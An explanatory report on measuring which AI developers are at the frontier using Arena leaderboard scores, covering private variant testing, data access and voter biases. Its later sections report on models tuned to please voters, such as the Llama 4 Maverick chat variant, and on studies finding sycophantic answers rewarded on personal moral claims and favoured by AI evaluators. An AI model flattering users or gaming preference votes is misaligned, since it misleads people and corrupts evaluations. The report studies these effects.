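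On 30 September Arena added Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 1,525 in ITHome's table for 5 to 11 October. A developer now needed 1,500 points to qualify. Meta had 1,494, Moonshot 1,488 and Z.ai 1,478, so all three dropped out, although their scores had fallen by no more than 6 points. The release had cut the count from at least five developers to two, Google and Anthropic, within about a month.

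Meta returned to the count with Muse Wonder, which had 1,511 points in ITHome's table for 9 to 15 November. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon led it by 15 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 19. The count was also three developers in the next two weekly tables and on Arena's own boards of 18 and 22 November.

The two developers that have dropped out of the count since March did so because their scores hardly improved while the top score rose. OpenAI had 1,481 points in March. In October its GPT-5.5 had 1,477, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten, where the lowest score was 1,494. Its best model was therefore between 31 and 48 points behind the leader, even though Arena had added the newer GPT-6 Astra in September. xAI had the second-highest score in March, 1,495. On 22 November none of its models was in the top fifteen, where the lowest score was 1,493, so it was at least 34 points behind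 the leader.

The top score on the text board rose only 24 points between March and late November, but that was enough to exclude every March rival that had not improved. Anthropic would still have qualified by one point with Claude Opus 4.6.

The count of three is a best estimate. In ITHome's table for 23 to 29 November, Claude Opus 5.5 is 20 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, give or take about 12, so the true gap could be from 8 to 32 points. Meta's gap could be from 3 to 27. Moonshot, the best-placed Chinese developer, is 39 points behind, give or take 11, so its exclusion is fairly safe. More votes would normally settle the doubtful cases, but Gemini 4 Carbon's vote total has stayed near 4,260 since mid-November, and its margin of error at 10 points.

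### The same rule on other boards

Under a 25-point rule, only one developer has usually counted as being at the frontier in web development. In LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), dated 9 January, Anthropic led with 1,511 points and OpenAI was 30 behind. Anthropic's model was the only one whose rank spread included first place. On text, by contrast, the AI Index found four developers level two months later.

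On 19 June Anthropic led with a score of 1,654. Arena's page for that day lists the best models at each price, and the next one down is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 61 points behind. Any other model less than 61 points behind must have cost at least as much as Anthropic's or had no listed price.

ITHome's table for 13 to 19 July, however, has Moonshot's Kimi K3 in first place, and on 21 August Moonshot and Alibaba were both within 25 points of the top. By early October, Kimi K3 had fallen to 14th, 159 points behind Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5.

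OpenAI came close in October, when GPT-6 Astra was 27 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in ITHome's table, partly because of an early score that didn't last. GPT-6 Astra fell from 1,786 points in October, plus or minus 11, to 1,764 in mid-November, a drop of twice the stated margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 2 points over the same weeks, widening the gap to 51 points.

The count can also change as a new leader's score settles. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the November tables at 1,838, based on only 1,215 votes, and fell to 1,822 two weeks later. Google's best score rose by one point in that time, but its distance from the top shrank from 70 points to 53. Under a 60-point rule, the count would have risen from one developer to three. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max also joined the board in those weeks. By the end of November, Google was 53 points behind, OpenAI 58 and Alibaba 70, so a 75-point rule would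 have counted four developers.

The next table applies three cut-offs to the published scores. The counts were calculated independently, and neither Arena nor ITHome publishes them. Counts with a plus sign are minimums because the weekly tables list only the top ten models and the leading Chinese ones. The two October weeks share a row because their scores and vote totals are identical.

| Board | Date in 2026 | Top score | Within 10 | Within 25 | Within 50 | Developers within 25 |
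|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | March | 1,503 | 3 | 4 | 6+ | Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI |
| Text | 31 Aug–6 Sep | 1,507 | 2+ | 5+ | 6+ | Anthropic, Meta, Google, Moonshot, Z.ai |
| Text | 5–18 Oct | 1,525 | 1 | 2 | 8+ | Google, Anthropic |
| Text | 16–29 Nov | 1,527 | 1 | 3 | 7+ | Google, Meta, Anthropic |
| Coding | 5–18 Oct | 1,562 | 1 | 5+ | 8+ | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Xiaomi |
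| Web development | 9 Jan | 1,511 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Anthropic |
| Web development | 5–18 Oct | 1,813 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Anthropic |
| Web development | 9–15 Nov | 1,838 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anthropic |
| Web development | 23–29 Nov | 1,822 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anthropic |

In October, at least five developers were within 25 points of the top score on the coding board, but only Anthropic was within that range on the web development board, where models build working pages. The coding board appears to cover programming questions from ordinary chats, since its vote totals are a fraction of the text board's. Some of the crowding on the coding board is noise. Xiaomi's model was 23 points behind the leader, and the uncertainty in that difference was about 25 points.

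On the image and video boards, too, only one developer met the 25-point rule. For image generation in late November, it was OpenAI, with Microsoft 52 points behind, though OpenAI fails the rule on text and web development. In ITHome's video table for the week before, it was Google, with xAI 52 points behind.

Arena's agent board, which ranks models on longer tasks that they carry out with tools, uses percentages, so a cut-off in points doesn't apply, but statistical ties can still be counted. In mid-October Anthropic's best model had a net improvement of 15.5% and OpenAI's had 13.1%. The uncertainty in the difference was about 5 percentage points, so the two were tied. In late November Anthropic had 27.4% and Google, in second place, had 18.3%. That gap is well outside the uncertainty of about 4 points, so Anthropic was alone at the top. The percentages can't safely be compared over longer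 periods, because Arena changed how it scores two of the underlying signals, on 30 September and 12 October, and noted after the second change that many models had shifted.

### The gap between the United States and China

Counting countries at the frontier raises the same difficulties as counting companies. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", and puts the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7%, or 39 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview. The lead had been 5 points in February 2025, so it grew between the two dates, although it moved up and down in between.

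The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes the gap as 2.7% and shrinking, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figure is a difference in results on scored tests, while the newer one is a difference in Arena points divided by an Arena score. The American lead on Arena did shrink a great deal between 2023 and early 2025, but the change of unit makes the decline look larger than it was.

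The table gives the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one, calculated from the same published scores.

| Date | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 5 | – |
| 9 January 2026 | – | 67 |
| March 2026 | 39 | – |
| 13–19 July 2026 | – | Chinese model first |
| 31 August–6 September 2026 | 18 | – |
| 5–18 October 2026 | 37 | 139 |
| 9–15 November 2026 | 39 | 151 |
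| 23–29 November 2026 | 39 | 70 |

On text, the gap was the same in late November as in March. The American model won about 56 votes in 100, so "nearly level" fairly describes what chatbot users would notice. "Closed" is too strong, because the lead is more than three times the uncertainty in the difference.

The web development scores have been less steady. A Chinese model went from first place to more than 130 points behind in under three months, and the gap then halved in two weeks. Most of the narrowing came from Alibaba's new model, and the rest came from the leader's score settling lower. A claim about which country leads in web development can therefore be out of date by the time people read it.

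### Convergence and turnover

Scores on the text board support the AI Index's general claim about convergence. In 2023 Google was 205 points behind OpenAI. On every date in 2026 with available scores, the second-placed developer has been within 18 points of the first, and at least six developers have been within 50. Most people would struggle to notice a 50-point gap over a few conversations.

The gap between the first and fourth developers was 22 points in March and no more than 18 in early September. By late November it had widened to between 34 and 39 points because Gemini 4 raised the top score, but it was still much smaller than the 97 points in the earlier edition.

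The developers at the frontier have changed faster than the gaps between their scores. The number within 25 points fell only from four in March to three in November, but just two of the original four remained, so a list of frontier developers from March would have been a poor guide by the end of the year. Meta, which had been last among the AI Index's eight selected providers, gained 177 points and took second place. Stanford HAI had allowed for this possibility, attributing Meta's flat scores to a slowdown in releases and noting that newer models might be on the way.

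Stanford HAI's broader conclusion, that capability no longer clearly separates the leading developers, has weaker support. It fits everyday chat, but it is a poor fit for web development, where Anthropic led by 30 points in January and by 53 in late November. The top web development score also rose much faster, by 311 points between January and late November (if that board's scale held steady), compared with 24 points on the text board between March and late November. When the top score rises slowly, followers have time to catch up, so the text board may be crowded partly because the best models have had little room to improve in voters' eyes.

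### Forecasting questions about first place

Several forecasting questions depend on who is first on Arena, and under their rules there is only one winner, even in a close race. *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, on the betting site Polymarket, pays out on the company in first place under the question's ranking rules. If a tie remains after the earlier tie-breaks, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, as in the rules' example of Google finishing ahead of xAI on equal scores. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, about 31 December 2025, also used alphabetical order. It used scores with style control on, Arena's default adjustment for length and formatting.

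On late November's scores, Google would win such a question. It led Meta by 15 points, but the payout would be the same for a lead of one point or 200. A high price on one company is therefore evidence that traders expect it to finish first, but gives little information about how many rivals are close behind. The price can be high because the company is far ahead, or because the deadline is near and nobody else is likely to release a model in time.

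The alphabetical rule favors Alibaba and Anthropic over Google, and Google over Meta, OpenAI and xAI. An exact tie for first is unlikely, but rounded scores are sometimes equal, as when Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points in the last week of November. If two such models tied for first and no earlier tie-break separated them, Google would get everything and Meta nothing, even though neither had an advantage in the votes.

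A play-money question, *what organization will top the llm*, treats ties differently. If two or more organizations tied for first on LMArena at the end of 2025, all of them would win. When its author wrote the rules, Google and OpenAI were tied. LMArena still showed shared ranks then, and its *Leaderboard Overview* from that period lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 as joint first, with 1,451 and 1,446 points. LMArena switched to unique ranks in November 2025, weeks before the question's deadline. With the same 5-point difference, Google and Anthropic would have been joint winners in October, but a reader going by the displayed rank in December would have named Google alone.

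## Private testing, unequal data and tuning for the vote

Counting developers by their Arena scores means assuming that the companies compete on equal terms. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that they did not. Their audit covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They concluded that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, and that the same companies received far more of the users' questions than anyone else. LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

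Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose Command and Aya models compete on the board. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began in 2024, when Cohere noticed that one of its models was appearing in few battles. LMArena also has a stake in the dispute, because its business depends on people trusting its rankings. However, much of the dispute is about arithmetic that anyone can check.

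### The private variants

A developer usually ends up with several variants of a new model, which differ in the last stages of training, and can use Arena's private tests to help choose which one to release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 of these pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues looked for private testing by running a script from January to March 2025 that started about 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so the script should not have affected the scores. They found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, plus another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images, but none from academic labs.

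The figure of 27 relies on the models' own answers, and the evidence for some of them is limited. Seven of the variants, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave only one to four answers each, identifying themselves as Llama, Meta's family of models. Other companies also build on Llama, so a few of the 27 may not have been Meta's. But the script also found 14 private models that it couldn't attribute to anyone, and LMArena's reply doesn't dispute the number.

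The practice was partly disclosed, although Singh and colleagues call it undisclosed. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had published rules that let developers test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. The rules did not mention testing several variants at once, and LMArena promised in its reply to add this. According to LMArena, any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, and Cohere had tested nine models before release since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were entered for the study. Cohere had to ask the organizers, in November 2024, to learn that others were testing multiple variants, and a smaller lab might never have asked.

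### How much luck there is in the best of ten

Suppose a developer enters ten identical variants and publishes the highest score. All ten have the same true score, μ, but each measured score is off by a random amount. The typical size of this error is the standard error, σ, which is about half the "plus or minus" that Arena prints. The highest of N measured scores is then expected to be

$$E[\max] = \mu + \sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

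φ is the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from it falls below x. The integral is an average of x, weighted by the chance that one of the N variants lands at x and the other N − 1 land below it. For ten variants m is 1.54, so with a standard error of 4 points, the best of ten will score about 6 points too high on average.

| Identical variants tested | m | Expected excess if σ is 4 points |
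|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 |

LMArena put the excess at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The appendix to Singh and colleagues' paper gives 17.7 points for the same case, but two simplifications explain most of the difference. The appendix uses an approximation, σ√(2 ln N), that overstates the excess when N is only 50; the exact formula gives 14.3 points. It also assumes that every battle has a winner. If about a third of battles are ties, scores vary less, so the standard error falls from 6.3 points to about 5.1 and the excess falls to 11 or 12.

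The excess from this kind of luck also shrinks after release, because new voters judge the chosen variant without any selection. If Arena pools all the votes, the excess halves once the new votes equal the test votes in number. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note presenting Arena's side, makes the same point and calls the remaining bias negligible after even a short period of continued testing.

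Singh and colleagues ran a real test by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. But each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, and two identical models with margins that wide will differ by about 12 points on average. A gap of 17 is therefore unremarkable, as LMArena said. The four models in between mostly show that a difference of a few ranks means little in that part of the leaderboard.

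A few points can still matter at the top of the leaderboard. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Meta's Muse Wonder by 15 points, and Gemini's score had a standard error of about 5. If Google had picked it from ten identical variants using the same votes that produced its score, about 8 of the 15 points would be luck. Nobody outside Google, Meta and Arena knows how many variants either company tried.

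### Real differences between variants

The paper's most quoted result is much larger, a gain of about 100 points in the best score from testing ten variants. It comes from a simulation in which the variants differ. Singh and colleagues drew the variants' scores from a bell curve centered on 1,200 and recorded the highest. LMArena objected that they had chosen the curve's width arbitrarily and that, for a given number of variants, the width determines the size of the gain.

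LMArena is right about this. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. The best and worst would then typically be 200 points apart, which is hard to believe of ten candidates for the same release. Elsewhere in the paper, the gain from 20 variants is about 50 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 27, so the two figures can't both come from the same curve.

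The evidence from actual models is more useful but more limited, since it comes from only one pair of variants from one company. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. The variants scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The uncertainty in that 38-point gap is about 34 points either way, so the variants probably did differ, but by anywhere from 4 to 72 points.

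Luck accounts for much less of the best variant's lead when the variants' true scores differ widely. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 4²), or 20.4, and the best of ten is expected to score 31 points above the average variant. About 30 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and only about one is luck. More votes will remove only the point that is due to luck.

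LMArena is right that luck adds only a few points, which wear off, and that the 100-point figure has no basis in Arena's data. But Singh and colleagues are right that a company able to try ten variants on Arena's own voters will tend to outscore an equally skilled rival that tries one, and that this advantage lasts. A 30-point advantage would exceed the width of a 25-point rule, so unequal testing could decide whether a company counts as a frontier developer.

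Whether this is unfair depends on what the score is for. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and LMArena has called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That view is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but less convincing for someone counting the companies at the frontier, because the variant that Arena's voters like best isn't necessarily the most capable.

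### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, gave a score of 1,417 on Arena for "an experimental chat version". That score put Meta second on the text board, but the version people could download was a different model.

LMArena responded within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the ranked model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

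That version came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all months older. The experimental version's success was partly due to the length and formatting of its answers. When Arena adjusted for them, it fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

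A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and that this one was optimized for chat and "also performs well on LM Arena". All Global News reproduced the remarks in *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores.

A fall from second to 32nd is far too large to be explained by the kind of luck that LMArena and Singh and colleagues were arguing about. The 27 private variants may have helped Meta find a version that voters liked, but Singh and colleagues never saw those variants' scores, so they couldn't show that the ranked model was the best of them. The main problem was that Arena had ranked one model and Meta had released another. A limit on private tests would not have prevented that, since one well-tuned variant would have been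 enough. Anyone counting frontier developers that week would have included Meta because of a model the public couldn't download.

### Who gets the data

Each battle also gives the developers of the two models a real user's question, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Closed models together had received 61.4%, 83 open-weight models 29.7%, and 41 models that the paper classes as fully open source 8.9%.

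LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles by its own statistics, and that the paper's lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. The disagreement is largely about which models count as open, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The shares are unequal for several reasons. Developers with more variants on Arena receive more questions. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every question sent to it, whereas one whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask for only 20% of the data. Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On one day in January 2025, an unreleased Google model appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the researchers sampled, while the peak for the start-up Reka was 5 out of 151. These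 are single-day highs from small samples, and a new model has to appear often to collect votes quickly. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to please users.

More data is an advantage largely because users often ask questions that have been asked before. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, and found that about a fifth of the questions were exact or near duplicates of another from the same month. Of the questions asked in December, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. Arena already filtered out some duplicate prompts, which should have reduced the benefit of memorizing them.

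#### The training experiment

To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in whether 0%, 30% or 70% of their training data came from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena. Another AI model, GPT-4o, compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
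|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, did not improve. Training on Arena data therefore seems to have made the model better at answering Arena's questions without making it more knowledgeable.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result is not evidence about Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but that correlation is across a group of models and may not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the two tests. LMArena is right that nobody has measured a 112% gain on Arena, but the experiment is still fair evidence that training on Arena data helps a model answer Arena's questions.

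The benefit for a leading company is probably much smaller. If ArenaHard win rates translated directly into Arena points, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 30% would add about 150 points, and raising it from 30% to 70% would add about 50 more. Companies at the top of the board already have plenty of chat data, so a little more from Arena should help them less than it helped a model that had none. The data is likely to matter most to newcomers, who have the least of it.

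Some developers have openly trained on such data. For example, Bansal and Maini (2025) say in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Google fine-tuned its open-weight Gemma models on Arena chats to raise their scores.

### Models retired without notice

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 seem to include any of those 47 that were inactive, so as few as 158 may have been retired without notice. Retirement affected 80% of closed models and 88% to 89% of open ones. LMArena did not dispute these figures and promised to mark retired models clearly.

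Retirement matters because a Bradley-Terry score links models through shared opponents. If users' questions change after a model leaves, its old results no longer show how it would do now, but they still affect other models' scores. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues retired one model halfway through, when the mix of tasks shifted, and the final order of the four changed.

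The example is deliberately extreme, and a board with hundreds of models has many more links between them. Most retired models are also old and far from the top. This complaint probably affects a count of frontier developers less than any other in the paper.

### What Arena changed

LMArena first proposed marking a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule it adopted on 18 September 2025 applies more broadly, to any model that a developer has tested anonymously and then released. Such a model carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes, but LMArena does not say how many that is. The tag addresses the luck in a selected score, which was the smaller problem, but not real differences between variants.

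Arena also has rules aimed at the Llama 4 problem. A developer that lists a model shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. An earlier version of these rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, already required developers to keep a listed model unchanged.

Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy as of October 2026.

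| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Not adopted; scores of unreleased variants stay private, and developers can withdraw them |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Not adopted; the only limit is what the system can handle |
| Retire closed and open models at equal rates | Not adopted |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
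| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena now openly states in writing that developers may test multiple variants, the practice that Singh and colleagues most wanted to end. It still shares conversations from those tests with the developers. Every battle must include at least one public model, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so private variants could in principle take part in up to 80% of battles.

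No audit from 2026 appears to have repeated the count of private variants on Arena. The closest follow-up, Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), treats Meta's 27 private variants as the only documented figure of its kind. Since outsiders can't see how many variants a company tried, Yang and Chen calculated how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant.

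How much luck a developer gains by testing more variants depends on how alike the variants are. On a fixed test, similar variants tend to get the same questions right, so each extra try adds less luck. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants add as much luck as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. On Arena, different users ask each variant different questions, so similarity should reduce the luck by less.

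Yang and Chen applied the method mainly to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by test scores. Of 394 gaps between neighboring models from different developers, 391 were too small to be significant even assuming no private testing. The top model's lead was significant under that assumption, and in their simplest calculation it remained significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27. They suggest that a leaderboard ask each developer how many variants it tested and publish how many hidden variants there could be, under stated assumptions, before a lead stopped being significant. Arena's policy does not require developers to disclose how many variants they tested.

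## What voters reward and what they cannot judge

A vote on Arena records which of two answers a user liked better, whether because it was correct or because it was clear, friendly or thorough. People tend to ask about things they don't know, so they often can't tell whether an answer is right. Counting frontier developers by votes therefore means counting the companies whose models please Arena's users, and pleasing users is related to capability but not the same as it.

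There is still a good case for using votes. Chiang and colleagues argue that an open website attracts fresh, varied questions that reflect how people use chatbots. By June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. Gostev (2026) pointed out in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, that preference votes also have no fixed ceiling. A test stops separating models once they all solve every question, but users can go on preferring one good answer to another. Pleasing the reader is also part of being useful, since a correct answer that nobody can follow doesn't help much. The harder problem is finding out how much of a score comes from presentation and how much from errors that voters missed.

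### Style control

Long, well-formatted answers win more often than short, plain ones. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, proposed a correction called style control, which LMSYS (2024) published in August 2024. For every battle, it records how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Length is counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the difference is taken relative to the total:

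$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\text{tokens}_A - \text{tokens}_B}{\text{tokens}_A + \text{tokens}_B}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The four differences then enter the Bradley-Terry formula beside the models' strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

The computer estimates the strengths θ and the style coefficients γ together. If longer answers win more often than the two models' strengths would predict, the length coefficient is positive. Each model's θ then estimates how it would do against rivals whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

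Length matters far more than the other three features. In a later version of the calculation, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a coefficient of 0.2381 for length and 0.0290 for headers. If that version scales each feature by its typical variation, as the original did, a typical difference in length is worth about 41 Arena points and a typical difference in headers about 5. Without the correction, a company could therefore cross a 25-point cut-off by making its model's answers longer.

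When Li and colleagues first applied style control, two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B came third.

The correction can remove too much. A model that works through a problem step by step will write longer answers and get more of them right, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem and planned randomized trials to settle it.

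It can also remove too little, because it covers only the features someone thought to measure. Arena later used an AI classifier to label the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Also adjusting for tone and emoji lowered xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, and raised Claude 3.7.

The most detailed check comes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. After they accounted for the models' identities and other formatting, an answer with a typical advantage in bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to about 54%. When they also accounted for length and language, the increase for bold text fell to 11%. Variety of vocabulary had a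 larger association with winning, at 17%, and Arena's original style control doesn't measure it.

Adjusting for formatting alone moved three Mistral models from second, third and ninth place to 15th, 24th and 33rd. An analyst counting the companies in the top ten could therefore include or drop Mistral depending on the adjustment. Adjusting for every feature moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places. But when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no sign that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. They recommend publishing both. A company in the top ten of both rankings has a stronger claim to be at the frontier than a company in the top ten of only one.

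### The biases Arena found in May 2026

Arena found two more biases when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. In these battles, the user starts by talking to one model, and the site then shows answers from two models picked at random. Users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

Arena corrected for both biases as it did for style, by adding a term for each to the Bradley-Terry formula on its text, vision, search and document boards. Suppose the left-hand answer wins 52 of 100 battles between equal models. The fitted formula would then include a left-side bonus of about 14 points, which would be left out of the models' scores. Arena's announcement doesn't give the size of either bias.

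Voters' preference for the company whose models they already use is a more serious problem for a count of developers than position bias. If Arena assigns sides at random, every model appears on the left about half the time, and the position bias mostly cancels out. Company loyalty doesn't cancel out, because it more often benefits developers whose models people already choose for ordinary chats. A single correction for all companies assumes that the advantage is equally large for each. If one company's users are unusually loyal, or its models' style is unusually distinctive, part of the advantage will remain in its score.

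The left-side bias isn't universal. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the left-hand answer won 49.94% of decisive votes on Compar:IA.

The new votes also changed what Arena measures. Their prompts follow an earlier conversation, tend to be longer and harder, and more often involve coding or detailed instructions. A model's score can therefore shift because the prompts changed, even if the model and users' tastes stayed the same.

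### Whether voters prefer agreeable answers to correct ones

Researchers at Meta, which competes on Arena, tested whether voters reward models for agreeing with them (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). They used 12,759 Arena battles in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly agrees with it). In a separate check, the grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of items.

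The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of battles, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Much of this gap of 8.6 percentage points was deserved. The gap was 14.2 points when users made a correct factual claim, which a good answer should agree with.

Worryingly, the gap grew to 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. A user might, for example, unfairly blame a friend for a quarrel and prefer the answer that takes the user's side. In Community Alignment, a set of comparisons collected in five countries to study differences in values, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. Arena's voters may therefore judge differently from people whom researchers ask to think about values. But the comparison doesn't separate agreement from other qualities of the winning answers, so it can't show that agreement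 won the votes.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a more controlled experiment, found no general preference for flattery among people. Researchers altered answers to introduce a particular fault and compared people's choices with those of AI evaluators. People chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, which is what chance would produce, while AI evaluators chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing Arena's voters with AI evaluators would probably make the problem of flattery worse.

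People do penalize errors they can see. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges chose between answers to research questions, and answers whose citations didn't match their own reference lists had a win rate about 10 percentage points lower. The win rate was about 12 points higher for answers with more diverse citations, but lower for answers with more citations in total. A reader can spot a mismatched reference without knowing the subject, but checking whether the cited paper supports the claim takes much more work.

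For *Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, three experts judged 100 comparisons that users had also judged. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. If the disagreements were random, a model that experts preferred 70% of the time would win only 57% of users' votes, and its lead would shrink from 147 Arena points to 50.

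These studies suggest that voters notice some errors, miss others, and are most likely to reward a wrong answer when it concerns their own conduct or relationships. They don't support the broader claim that voters prefer pleasant falsehoods to the truth.

### Why easy questions bring scores together

If both models answer a question well, the voter can only choose by taste. Suppose that two models answer 85 of every 100 prompts equally well, because those prompts are easy, and votes on them split evenly. On the other 15, the stronger model wins 70% of the time. Its overall win rate is then 53%, which is a lead of 21 rating points, so both companies would count as being at the frontier under a 25-point rule. On the hard prompts alone, the lead would be 147 points.

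As models improve, fewer of their answers fail outright. Gostev counted how often users marked both answers as bad in battles between Arena's top 25 models. The rate fell from 17–20% before reasoning models arrived to about 9% by early 2026. On expert software questions it was still 13%, down from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024. Users' requests have become more ambitious over time, which may explain part of that difference.

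LMArena tried to reveal the hidden differences between models with a separate leaderboard for difficult questions. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, published in November 2025, describes using an AI model to identify prompts that show expert-level reasoning. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. The classification is based only on the prompt, so "expert" describes the question, not the voter's qualifications.

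Expert prompts separated the models better. With the same number of votes in each sample, the scores of the top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on a broader set of hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. The vote counts need to match because a smaller sample would spread the scores more by chance.

Two models sometimes swap places on expert prompts. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with xAI's Grok 4.1 in December 2025. Grok led by 5 points on general prompts, 1,465 to 1,460, but Claude led by 105 on expert prompts, enough to win about 65% of votes. If one of these models topped the leaderboard, a rule that counts companies within 25 points of the leader would include both companies on general prompts but only Anthropic on expert prompts.

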